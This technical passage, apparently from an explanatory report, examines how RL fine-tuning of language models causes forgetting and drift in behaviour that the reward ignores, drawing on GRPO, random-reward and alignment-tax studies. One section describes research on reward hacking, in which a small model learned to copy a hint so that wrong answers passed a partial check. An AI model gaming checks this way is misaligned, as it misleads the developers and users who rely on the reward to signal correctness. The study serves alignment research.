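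The most informative results come from 292 held-out problems that the starting model solved on some attempts but fewer than half, with 64 responses to each. After ordinary GRPO, the model solved 40.8 percent of these problems more than 80 percent of the time, but no longer solved 11.0 percent at all. With review, 46.2 percent passed the 80 percent mark and 6.8 percent were lost. Ordinary GRPO therefore strengthened almost four problems for every one it lost, and review prevented about a third of those losses without reducing the gains.

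Review raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.1. But reviewing random old prompts, mastered or not, raised it to 62.9, and reviewing random mastered prompts raised it to 62.4. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from seeing old problems again rather than from protecting mastered ones in particular. This weakens the benchmark gain as evidence of forgetting, though the gain still supports replay as a remedy.

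If the model starts to fail on a prompt it had mastered, training tends to restore the skill. One wrong answer in a sampled group makes the advantages nonzero, so training reinforces the correct answers again. This works only if the prompt comes up again before the skill is gone. The math model's historical knowledge has no such safeguard, because a wrong date never affects the reward.

### When training has not yet reached the skill

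Researchers had already found a more severe version of the problem in agents that play games. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides the situations in a task into close ones, which an agent meets from the beginning, and far ones, which it reaches only after learning to deal with the close ones. Fine-tuning can destroy a pretrained agent's skill in the far situations before the agent reaches them.

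Interference appeared in an experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player moves through a series of rooms. An agent was pretrained only on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned on the whole game from the first room. While it was learning the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. That rate began to recover only when the agent reached Room 7 again, after about 20 million steps, and it never returned to its original level. Agents that also rehearsed the pretrained behavior on stored situations kept a stable success rate.

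One experiment in NetHack, a complex dungeon game, started with a network trained to imitate a rule-based program. The network scored about 5,000 points but rarely got past the first level. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning made it worse. Adding a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy in the situations the agent encountered during fine-tuning raised the score above 10,000.

Even so, this penalty was poor at preserving one skill, solving the box-pushing puzzles on NetHack's Sokoban level. The agent encountered none of these puzzles early in training, so the penalty wasn't computed on them then. A similar penalty preserved the skill when computed on stored games played by the rule-based program, which included the puzzles. The KL penalty described earlier has the same limitation as the first penalty, since it covers only the prompts encountered in training.

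The Sokoban skill seems to have been lost through neglect, and interference may be only part of the cause. Agents trained with the stored games kept the skill and also scored higher than agents with ordinary fine-tuning. But solving the puzzles brings no immediate points, so ordinary training also favored strategies that skipped them, even though the equipment they unlock is valuable later. The Room 7 result is a clearer case of interference, because the agent could not yet reach the room and so wasn't choosing to avoid it.

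A skill with many steps can also fail long before the model has forgotten most of it. In a simulated robot task, the success rate on one stage had fallen to zero while the network still assigned high probability to some of the correct actions. Errors compound in the same way when the math model writes a ten-step solution. If each step is correct 99 percent of the time, the whole solution is correct about 90 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that falls to about 60 percent.

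Wołczyk and colleagues did not test networks above 1 billion parameters. Training on short math problems also differs from training on a game, because every math prompt is available from the start. The closest parallel in language models is a long task with tools, where the model reaches later stages only by getting through earlier ones. The comparison suggests a worse outcome for skills outside the training task. Math training never includes history questions, so a model that loses historical knowledge cannot begin to recover it the way the game agent recovered its skill in Room 7.

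### Changes that training did not aim for

A single update can also change a game-playing agent's behavior in many situations where nothing needed to change. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that estimate the value of each available action and take the one with the highest estimate. In a standard agent playing Atari games, one update based on 32 recorded moves changed the preferred action in roughly 10 percent of all situations. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates this would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

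Most of this churn did not improve play. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still altered the preferred action in about 5 percent of situations. Churn remained high even when Schaul and colleagues fixed the training data and the values the network was learning to predict. It fell sharply only when they froze most of the network and trained a simple linear layer on top. This suggests that the shared, adjustable features inside a deep network are an important source of churn.

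These percentages do not carry over to language models. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action can switch actions after a tiny change if two values are nearly equal, whereas the same change would shift a language model's probabilities only slightly. But a flat reward curve still doesn't show that a language model's policy has stopped changing. Churn can also help. It made the game-playing agents try a wider range of actions, and in many games their performance collapsed when Schaul and colleagues removed both churn and deliberate random moves.

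On-policy training may disturb a language model less than SFT does. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for its circuit, the attention heads that mattered most for the answers. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads. After two passes through the data, the SFT model's circuit still included 59.0 percent of them, compared with 72.5 percent for the reinforcement-trained model. The reinforcement-trained model also kept more of its earlier abilities, although its outputs had moved further from the starting model's in KL divergence, the measure that Shenfeld and colleagues use to predict forgetting.

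The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the original circuit contains just over half of all the model's heads. A random selection the size of the SFT model's circuit would include about 46 percent of the original heads, and one the size of the reinforcement model's circuit would include about 51 percent. Both circuits include more of the original heads than that, and the reinforcement model's does so by a wider margin. But the researchers found the circuits using chemistry questions, so the overlap covers the heads used for the trained subject rather than those used for the abilities at risk. Their method also applies reinforcement to a model that has already gone through SFT, so the higher overlap would mean that reinforcement restored parts of the original circuit, not just that it left them unchanged.

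## Drift among responses that earn the same reward

Interference can change a behavior on prompts that training never includes. On the trained prompts, a behavior can also drift between two forms that earn the same reward. If the math model writes some correct solutions clearly and others tersely, training generally changes their proportions even though both earn 1.

### One step with three kinds of response

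Suppose that on a certain problem the math model writes a terse correct solution with probability 0.30, a clear correct solution with probability 0.10 and a wrong one with probability 0.60. The model has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each kind of response. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum. The expected reward $J$ is the total probability of a correct solution, 0.40. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes each logit $\theta_i$ by

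$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$ and $r_i$ its reward. With a step size of 1, the terse logit changes by 0.30 × 0.60 = +0.18, the clear logit by 0.10 × 0.60 = +0.06 and the wrong logit by 0.60 × (−0.40) = −0.24.

Both correct styles have the same advantage, 0.60. The update reinforces the terse style more because it appears in three times as many samples as the other. Its share of correct solutions rises from 75.0 to 77.2 percent, even though the reward does not depend on style.

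An idealized update that only reweights responses by their reward would keep the ratio of the two correct styles at three to one. It multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta(r_i - J)}$, which is the same for both styles, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an update of this form in its analysis of GRPO. That update divides each sample's contribution by the probability of the sampled token, which cancels the advantage that common responses get from being sampled more often.

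| | Terse, correct | Clear, correct | Wrong | Terse share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 75.0% |
| After a gradient step | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 | 77.2% |
| After reweighting | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.356 | 75.0% |

Reweighting can match any success rate that the gradient step reaches and still keep the terse share at 75 percent. The clear style's loss of share therefore adds no reward, so it counts as neglect under the definitions given earlier. Among policies with the same reward, the reweighted policy is also the closest to the starting model in KL divergence, with the trained model as the first argument. This closeness matters for how much a model forgets.

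The shift continues as training goes on. If the math model takes many small gradient steps, terse solutions make up 89 percent of its correct solutions when its success rate reaches 90 percent, and 96 percent when it reaches 99 percent. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same outcome for an idealized form of GRPO. As long as the check is better than chance, the kind of correct response that was most probable at the start eventually ends up with all the probability.

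### The split between two accepted classes

A real network has no separate logit for each kind of response. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive an equation that also covers responses that share weights. They study when accepted errors come to make up a larger share of the responses that pass the check. An accepted error is a wrong response that passes, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

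Let $A$ and $B$ be two classes that together contain every accepted response, and let $N$ be the rejected responses. The probability of acceptance is $p$, and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that belong to $A$. The log-odds $z = \log(P(A)/P(B))$ rise when $A$ gains on $B$. Each class $S$ also has a gradient $s_S = \nabla \log P(S)$, the direction in which a change of weights raises the log-probability of that class fastest. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, then

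$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[\,q\,\|s_A - s_B\|^2 + (s_A - s_B)\cdot(s_B - s_N)\right]$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the squared length of a vector. In the paper, $A$ stands for accepted errors and $B$ for correct responses. Moya and colleagues call the part with $q$ "hack bias" and the inner product "correctness-to-hack leakage".

The derivation takes three facts. First, the log-odds change at the rate $(s_A - s_B)\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the expected reward. Second, every accepted response earns 1, so $g = p\,[q s_A + (1-q)s_B]$. Third, the probabilities of the three classes always add up to 1, so $g + (1-p)s_N = 0$. Combining the last two gives

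$$g = p(1-p)\left[q s_A + (1-q)s_B - s_N\right]$$

and substituting this into the rate of change gives the equation.

The algebra requires only that both classes have nonzero probability and earn the same reward, so the equation applies to any property that the check doesn't detect. $A$ could also be terse solutions, solutions that mix two languages, or solutions that flatter the user. Accepted errors are the case where the undetected property is correctness.

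Hack bias expresses self-reinforcement: a class that makes up more of the accepted responses contributes more to the update. But it is never negative, even for a rare class, so it doesn't show by itself which class will gain. Rearranging the equation to treat both classes alike makes this clearer:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\|s_A - s_B\|^2 + (s_A - s_B)\cdot\left(\tfrac{s_A+s_B}{2} - s_N\right)\right]$$

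The part with $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$ now favors whichever class makes up more than half of the accepted responses. The inner product shows whether moving from rejected responses toward accepted ones also moves the model from $B$ toward $A$. In the three-response example, with terse solutions as $A$, self-reinforcement is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and leakage is zero. Multiplying 0.5 by $p(1-p) = 0.24$ gives 0.12, which is the difference between the logit changes of +0.18 and +0.06.

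Leakage can favor the rarer style. Suppose that the starting probabilities are reversed, with clear correct solutions at 0.30 and terse ones at 0.10, and that wrong solutions tend to be long. The model has an extra weight for length, and raising it by 1 adds 0 to the logit of terse solutions, 1 to that of clear solutions and 2 to that of wrong ones. A gradient step of size 1 lowers this weight by 0.30, mainly because the wrong solutions are long, which also lowers the logit of clear solutions. In total, the terse logit rises by 0.06 and the clear logit falls by 0.12, so the terse share of correct solutions grows from 25.0 to 28.5 percent. In the rearranged equation, self-reinforcement contributes −0.75 and leakage +1.5.

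Moya and colleagues point out that the equation describes only the current moment. The gradients change as the weights change, so a class that is gaining now may lose later. The equation also averages over all training prompts, so a style can gain overall while losing on some of them. Training with finite steps and optimizers such as Adam also departs from the exact gradient.

They first tested the predictions in a contextual bandit, a simple problem in which each episode is a single choice. When errors made up 10 percent of accepted responses at the start, reward and correctness improved together. When errors started at 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout.

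The researchers tested Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, on replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with these two digits right and earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement, the researchers fine-tuned the model on equal proportions of correct answers and wrong answers that passed the check, plus some answers that failed it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

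Since the mixture was balanced, there was little initial difference for self-reinforcement to amplify. Copying a hint is probably easier to learn than applying the rules, which would appear as leakage in the equation. An early chance lead for copying is a less likely explanation, because correct answers would have taken the lead in about half of the runs, and average correctness across the five runs fell. The task was designed to make cheating easy, though, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about ordinary training.

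### What the training record cannot settle

Moya and colleagues also ask whether a developer could control the split using only the information that training already produces. They imagine a controller that adjusts every update and has access to all prompts, responses, rewards and gradients, but has no information about correctness beyond the check. The controller must make accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely.

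They prove that no such controller can guarantee success. Suppose the accepted responses fall into two groups, one correct and one wrong. The check accepts both, so the training record is the same whichever group is correct, and the controller makes the same adjustments. To succeed, it must make the wrong group less likely without making the correct group less likely. The same adjustments can't do that in both cases, and more rewards from the same check wouldn't help. The same reasoning rules out a guaranteed way to detect whether the accepted responses contain any errors.

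The result covers the KL penalty, which depends only on the current policy and the starting model. The penalty limits how far the split can move but not in which direction. For training that begins at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, Moya and colleagues show that the KL divergence never exceeds $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the initial probability of acceptance. The probability of any class can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. With $p_0 = 0.40$ and the $\beta$ of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the bounds are 15 for the divergence and 2.7 for the change in probability. The second bound has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 would take a $\beta$ of 30. A weaker penalty may work better in practice than this worst case suggests.

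The impossibility result is easier to avoid when the property of interest is clarity. The proof assumes that the controller does not know which class each accepted response belongs to. Readers can tell a clear solution from a terse one, and the training record contains the solutions, so a controller with a reliable measure of clarity would have this information. The result is harder to avoid for properties that are hard to judge from the text, such as whether a stated chain of reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

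In the digit task, Moya and colleagues supplied the missing information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. They used the audits to train the model away from accepted errors, in a direction chosen not to slow the growth of reward. Correctness on test prompts reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted response and 95.2 percent when they audited a random quarter. A model of the same size could therefore earn nearly full reward and remain correct, and it lost correctness under ordinary GRPO because nothing in the training preserved it.

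### Chance in the sampled responses

The equation averages over all the responses a model might write, but a real step uses only a few. Return to the original example, with terse correct solutions at 0.30 and clear ones at 0.10, and suppose the math model samples eight responses. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and averages the update over the group, the log-odds of terse against clear change by

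$$\Delta z = \eta\,(1-\bar r)\,\frac{n_T - n_C}{8}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of terse and clear correct solutions. Suppose three of the eight are correct. If at least two of the three are terse, the terse style gains. Otherwise the clear style gains, which happens in about 16 percent of such groups.

Over all possible groups, a step of size 1 changes the log-odds by +0.105 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The average is slightly below 0.12 because the update uses the group's mean reward in place of the true expected reward. In a single step, the random variation is therefore about as large as the systematic change. If the math model instead takes 100 steps of size 0.01, with new responses each time, the average total change stays near 0.105, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.011 because the random variations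 largely cancel. Larger groups also reduce the random variation, but not the systematic change.

Chance can also determine which style self-reinforcement favors. If terse and clear correct solutions both start at 0.20, the expected change is zero, but one group of eight typically moves the log-odds by about 0.12 either way. The style that gets ahead then contributes more samples and tends to stay ahead. After enough training, one style would dominate in almost every run, terse in about half of them and clear in the rest.

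### Training on random rewards

Researchers can study drift on its own by using a reward that ignores the response. If a coin flip determines each reward, every response has an expected advantage of zero. The average update is then also zero to first order, and in Rad and colleagues' idealized analysis such a reward leaves all proportions unchanged. Any consistent change in behavior must therefore come from another part of the algorithm.

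*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with randomly assigned rewards to train the open mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were accurate. The paper also tracked code reasoning, in which the model writes program code as part of its solution without running it. With spurious rewards, the share of solutions with code reasoning rose from 65 to over 90 percent. Lambert, a co-author, notes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that code reasoning and MATH-500 accuracy were correlated during training. On this account, the accuracy gain was a side effect of the drift toward code reasoning.

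Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one batch can change the probability of a token. With the common setting of 0.2, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by 20 percent. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but one that starts at 0.60 can rise to 0.72. Random rewards reinforce and discourage tokens equally often, so without clipping the effects would roughly cancel. Clipping stops the reinforcement of rare tokens after a smaller increase, so probability shifts toward whatever the model already does most, which for Qwen2.5-Math was code reasoning.

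Other experiments support part of this account. Entropy measures how varied a model's responses are, and it falls as the model concentrates on its most common ones. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that random rewards lowered entropy in base models from three families when the clipping limits were equal in both directions. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment several times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, following the settings of Shao and colleagues, with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it.

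Chen and colleagues nevertheless reject clipping as the cause of the higher accuracy. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped part. This calculation is less decisive than the runs because, under random rewards, the unclipped part points in a different direction for each response and largely cancels out. Clipping's much smaller push, which always favors common tokens, could still have a larger effect over a whole run.

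Their own explanation is that strong models can benefit more because they write fewer wrong responses that a coin flip could reward. They define the damage from random rewards as the total advantage that correct responses would have received under accurate rewards, minus the total they actually receive. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, the expected damage is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which is 4 when 8 of 16 responses are correct and 3 when 12 are. But accurate rewards would have given the correct responses this same total, so random rewards give them no advantage on average. The formula may explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models, but it doesn't explain why accuracy should rise.

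A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement began. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8 percent. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and on an uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards produced stable gains. Training with random rewards may therefore have drawn out remembered answers. But contamination alone does not seem to explain the gains. Chen and colleagues found no comparable gain in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too. They found one in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, although that model's base and teacher also show signs of contamination.

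Part of the gain may also come from how researchers measured the model's performance before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official releases and standardized evaluations, and they argue that training should at least beat better prompting. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues to their original paper, reports that a "spurious" prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 percent over the default prompt, without any training. Much of the effect of random rewards is therefore probably a change in how the model approaches problems it could already solve.

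The dispute is mainly about accuracy and does not challenge the finding that code reasoning became much more common, although no reward depended on it. There is fairly strong evidence that clipping makes a policy more concentrated, which would favor a habit the model already showed 65 percent of the time. It is weaker evidence that the same habit would grow in another model. Shao and colleagues report that spurious rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2, which they attribute to the lack of a comparable habit to amplify.

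### Systematic and random drift in repeated runs

Repeating a run from the same starting model with new random samples helps distinguish systematic drift from random drift. Systematic drift moves the behavior in the same direction nearly every time, so the average change over many runs is not zero. Purely random drift scatters the runs on both sides of the starting point, so the average change stays near zero. If one style gains an early lead by chance and self-reinforcement then amplifies it, the runs end up in two clusters far apart. The average change could then be near zero even though the behavior changed a great deal in every run.

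One run can't show whether a behavior drifted randomly or shifted systematically, and a few runs give only weak evidence. If a behavior is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, it will move in the same direction in all of five independent runs one time in sixteen. Changing the batch size is another check, because larger batches should reduce random scatter but leave a systematic shift in place.

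Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, repeated random-reward training enough times to show how much the results vary between runs. They trained saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination is unlikely to explain the gains. One checkpoint, from shortly after the developers switched to more specialized training data, started at 13.5 percent accuracy. Eight runs with random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points, but most of the gain came from four runs that ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. With correct rewards, all four runs from an earlier checkpoint rose from 2.5 percent to between 61.5 and 90.5 percent.

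The average gain from random rewards varied widely across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points at only three. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the 13.5 percent checkpoint 16 times on stored responses from an earlier checkpoint. The average gain was 4.5 points, but about 4.2 of those points came from a single run that reached 80.0 percent. An average like this is a poor guide to what a typical run does, and the best run is an even worse guide.

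How far random updates can move the model depends strongly on the prompt and the behavior it elicits from the starting model, so the scatter isn't pure luck. Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random tokens and ran 32 trials from a checkpoint with 20.5 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose as high as 68.5 percent when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, but stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent when the prompt contained only random tokens. These experiments measured accuracy rather than style, but they show why a habit that grows in one random-reward run may not grow in the next.

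## Lost skills and distance from the starting model

The drift described so far happens on the prompts a model trains on. Someone who uses the math model to translate a letter or fix a script depends on skills that math training never exercises. Researchers have measured losses of such skills since the early models trained on human preferences.

### The alignment tax

To build InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses that people had written, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that people preferred the new model's responses to GPT-3's, but that it did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. These covered reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and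 translation from French to English. They called this loss of other abilities an alignment tax.

They reduced the tax by mixing more of GPT-3's original kind of training into the reinforcement stage. The model then maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}\right) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{pre}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

where $\pi_{SFT}$ is the model after the first stage, $D_{pre}$ is the pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets how much that text counts. The losses shrank considerably, and people liked the responses just as much. On HellaSwag the new model even beat GPT-3, though it still trailed on the other three tests.

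The OpenAI researchers also tried strengthening the KL penalty. This lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP, whereas a suitable value of $\gamma$ reversed those losses with only a small drop in reward. Most of the loss in that comparison therefore came from neglect. Pretraining text probably worked better because it exercises a much wider range of skills than the prompts the penalty covers.

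In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic report that the effect of preference training on other skills depends on model size. Their smaller models did worse on a wide range of evaluations after training. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also included worked examples. Some of the improvement probably came from recognizing what kind of answer was wanted, since worked examples supply the same information. Lin and colleagues later reduced the loss of skills by averaging the model's weights from before and after training.

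### Old skills under two kinds of training

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement with SFT at equal performance on a new task, which neither of the 2022 studies had done. Besides the math questions described earlier, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on tool use, in which the model must write the correct call to a software interface. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator. Every reinforcement run used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

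The SFT runs used the same prompts with correct responses from other models. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the math solutions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the chemistry questions, and another robot model supplied the demonstrations. The researchers measured forgetting in the language models with six benchmarks that cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. They also tested whether the robot model could still open and close drawers.

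A higher learning rate tends to increase both learning and forgetting, so comparing one reinforcement run with one SFT run would be unreliable. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and found the best old-skill score each method achieved at each level of new-task performance. Under reinforcement, old skills stayed nearly level in math and the other tasks. Under SFT, they declined, most steeply in math, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp drop. In chemistry and tool use, the steepest losses came as the model approached its highest accuracy on the new task.

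Both methods started from the same model and reached similar accuracy on the new task, but one of them kept the old skills, so the extra loss under SFT was unnecessary and counts as neglect by the definitions used here. However, the researchers fitted the curves only to models within two points of the best trade-off, so the curves show what a developer can achieve with well-chosen settings. The size of the gap may also depend on the teacher, R1, which writes long deliberations that a small instruction-following model would rarely produce by itself. SFT on more familiar solutions might have done less damage.

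### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what determines how much a model forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than were practical with language models, so they used a small three-layer network instead. Given an image of a handwritten digit, the network must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The task therefore has many equally good policies, like the math model's task.

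They first trained the network on this task and on recognizing clothing in FashionMNIST, a standard set of small images. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. One SFT scheme labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another split the even digits at random between two labels and the odd digits between two others. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity. They saved about 500 models for each method, including some from the middle of a run.

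Forgetting followed the same curve for reinforcement learning and both SFT schemes when plotted against the KL divergence between the starting and trained models. The divergence was measured on the digit task, with the starting model as the first argument. Shenfeld and colleagues call the relationship between forgetting and KL divergence an empirical forgetting law. They compared KL divergence with other measures of change by fitting a quadratic curve to each and computing R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

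| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two versions | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly, because some runs changed the weights a lot without much forgetting, while forgetting was substantial in others after only a small change. The researchers also tested the idea that reinforcement forgets less because it changes only a few weights. In their runs, the apparent sparsity came from using bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small changes. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

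The two directions of the divergence performed almost equally well, which matters because the theoretical argument for on-policy training concerns the direction with the trained model first. In the language models, the fit using the direction with the starting model first was looser, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noisy estimates and note that the errors average zero. But the errors of an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term always average zero, so this is little evidence about whether something other than divergence also matters.

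Their best test of the law used "oracle" labels. For each digit, they took the starting network's probabilities, removed the wrong answers and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Of all labels that give perfect accuracy, these stay closest to the starting model. SFT on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement did. They also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained one, and the second network matched the first on both tasks. So in this small network, forgetting depended on the distribution that training aimed for rather than on the training method. Reinforcement's modest losses were at least partly due to neglect, since the new task could be learned with less forgetting.

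### Fresh samples and negative examples

GRPO's fresh samples or its use of wrong responses could explain why it forgets less than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two factors by training on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| | Learns only from correct responses | Also learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's responses | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Outside responses | SFT | SimPO |

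In 1–0 Reinforce, correct responses have a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so the model learns only from its own correct responses. SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct response from one outside source over a wrong response from another. The two methods that used the current model's responses caused little forgetting and kept the model closer to its starting point for the same accuracy, while SimPO behaved much like SFT. On-policy data therefore seems to matter more than negative examples. However, SimPO differs from SFT in its type of loss as well as its use of negative examples, because a simpler method with negative examples was too unstable to train.

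The theoretical explanation begins with a single prompt and a finite set of possible responses. Let $p$ be the current policy, $S$ the set of correct responses and $q$ any policy that is always correct. Then

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{KL}\left(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\right) - \log p(S)$$

where $p(\cdot\mid S)$ is what remains of $p$ after discarding wrong responses and rescaling. The last term is the same for every perfect policy. The first is zero only if $q$ keeps the original proportions among correct responses.

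In the earlier example, the math model wrote a terse correct solution with probability 0.30, a clear correct one with probability 0.10 and a wrong one with probability 0.60. Perfect accuracy requires a divergence from the starting model of at least −ln 0.40, or 0.92. A policy that writes 75 percent terse and 25 percent clear solutions has this minimum divergence. A policy that always writes clear solutions is equally accurate but has a divergence of 2.30, which is 1.39 higher.

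Shenfeld and colleagues describe reinforcement as two repeated steps. The first discards the current policy's wrong responses, and the second moves to the policy nearest to what remains, among those the model can represent. By their theorem, this process converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting model, with the trained model as the first argument of the divergence. The theorem requires the representable policies to form an exponential family, in which each log-probability is a linear function of the parameters apart from a normalizing term. It also requires that a perfect policy be representable, at least as a limit, and that the second step be exact or have errors with a finite sum. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the exponential-family condition.

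The condition on errors is also too weak to guarantee the stated result. Suppose one inexact step turns the 75–25 split into 90–10, an error of about 0.09, and every later step is exact. Exact steps preserve the proportions among correct responses, so the policy stays at 90–10 even though the total error is finite. Real updates are inexact from the start, and small gradient steps favor the more common style, as the earlier calculation showed.

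That still leaves the model close to where it started. The next table compares three ways of reaching 90 percent success in the same example. The last row is a hypothetical case in which SFT uses only clear solutions.

| Policy at 90% success | Terse | Clear | KL, trained model first | KL, starting model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Small gradient steps | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
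| SFT on clear solutions | 0.01 | 0.89 | 1.73 | 1.88 |

Gradient training ends slightly farther from the starting model than the minimum distance, while SFT on a style that the model rarely uses ends much farther away. This supports the claim that reinforcement tends to stay close, but not that it finds the closest solution. Readers might well prefer the SFT policy, since greater distance does not make a response worse. Any harm would come from side effects on other prompts, which the theorem does not cover.

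### Two modes, and data that goes stale

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data using different models, but explained it differently. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or solving an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They then measured the average change across the other tasks, a math test and two safety tests. For SFT, they used responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The next table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points.

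| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

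In half of these cases, GRPO learned more than SFT and still forgot almost nothing, so learning less does not fully explain its small losses. Part of SFT's damage was probably to the way the model answers. Llama 3.1 8B originally won 41.6 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation. After SFT on Countdown it won none, though a model that had only lost some knowledge would probably still win a few. After GRPO on the same puzzles, it won 42.0 percent.

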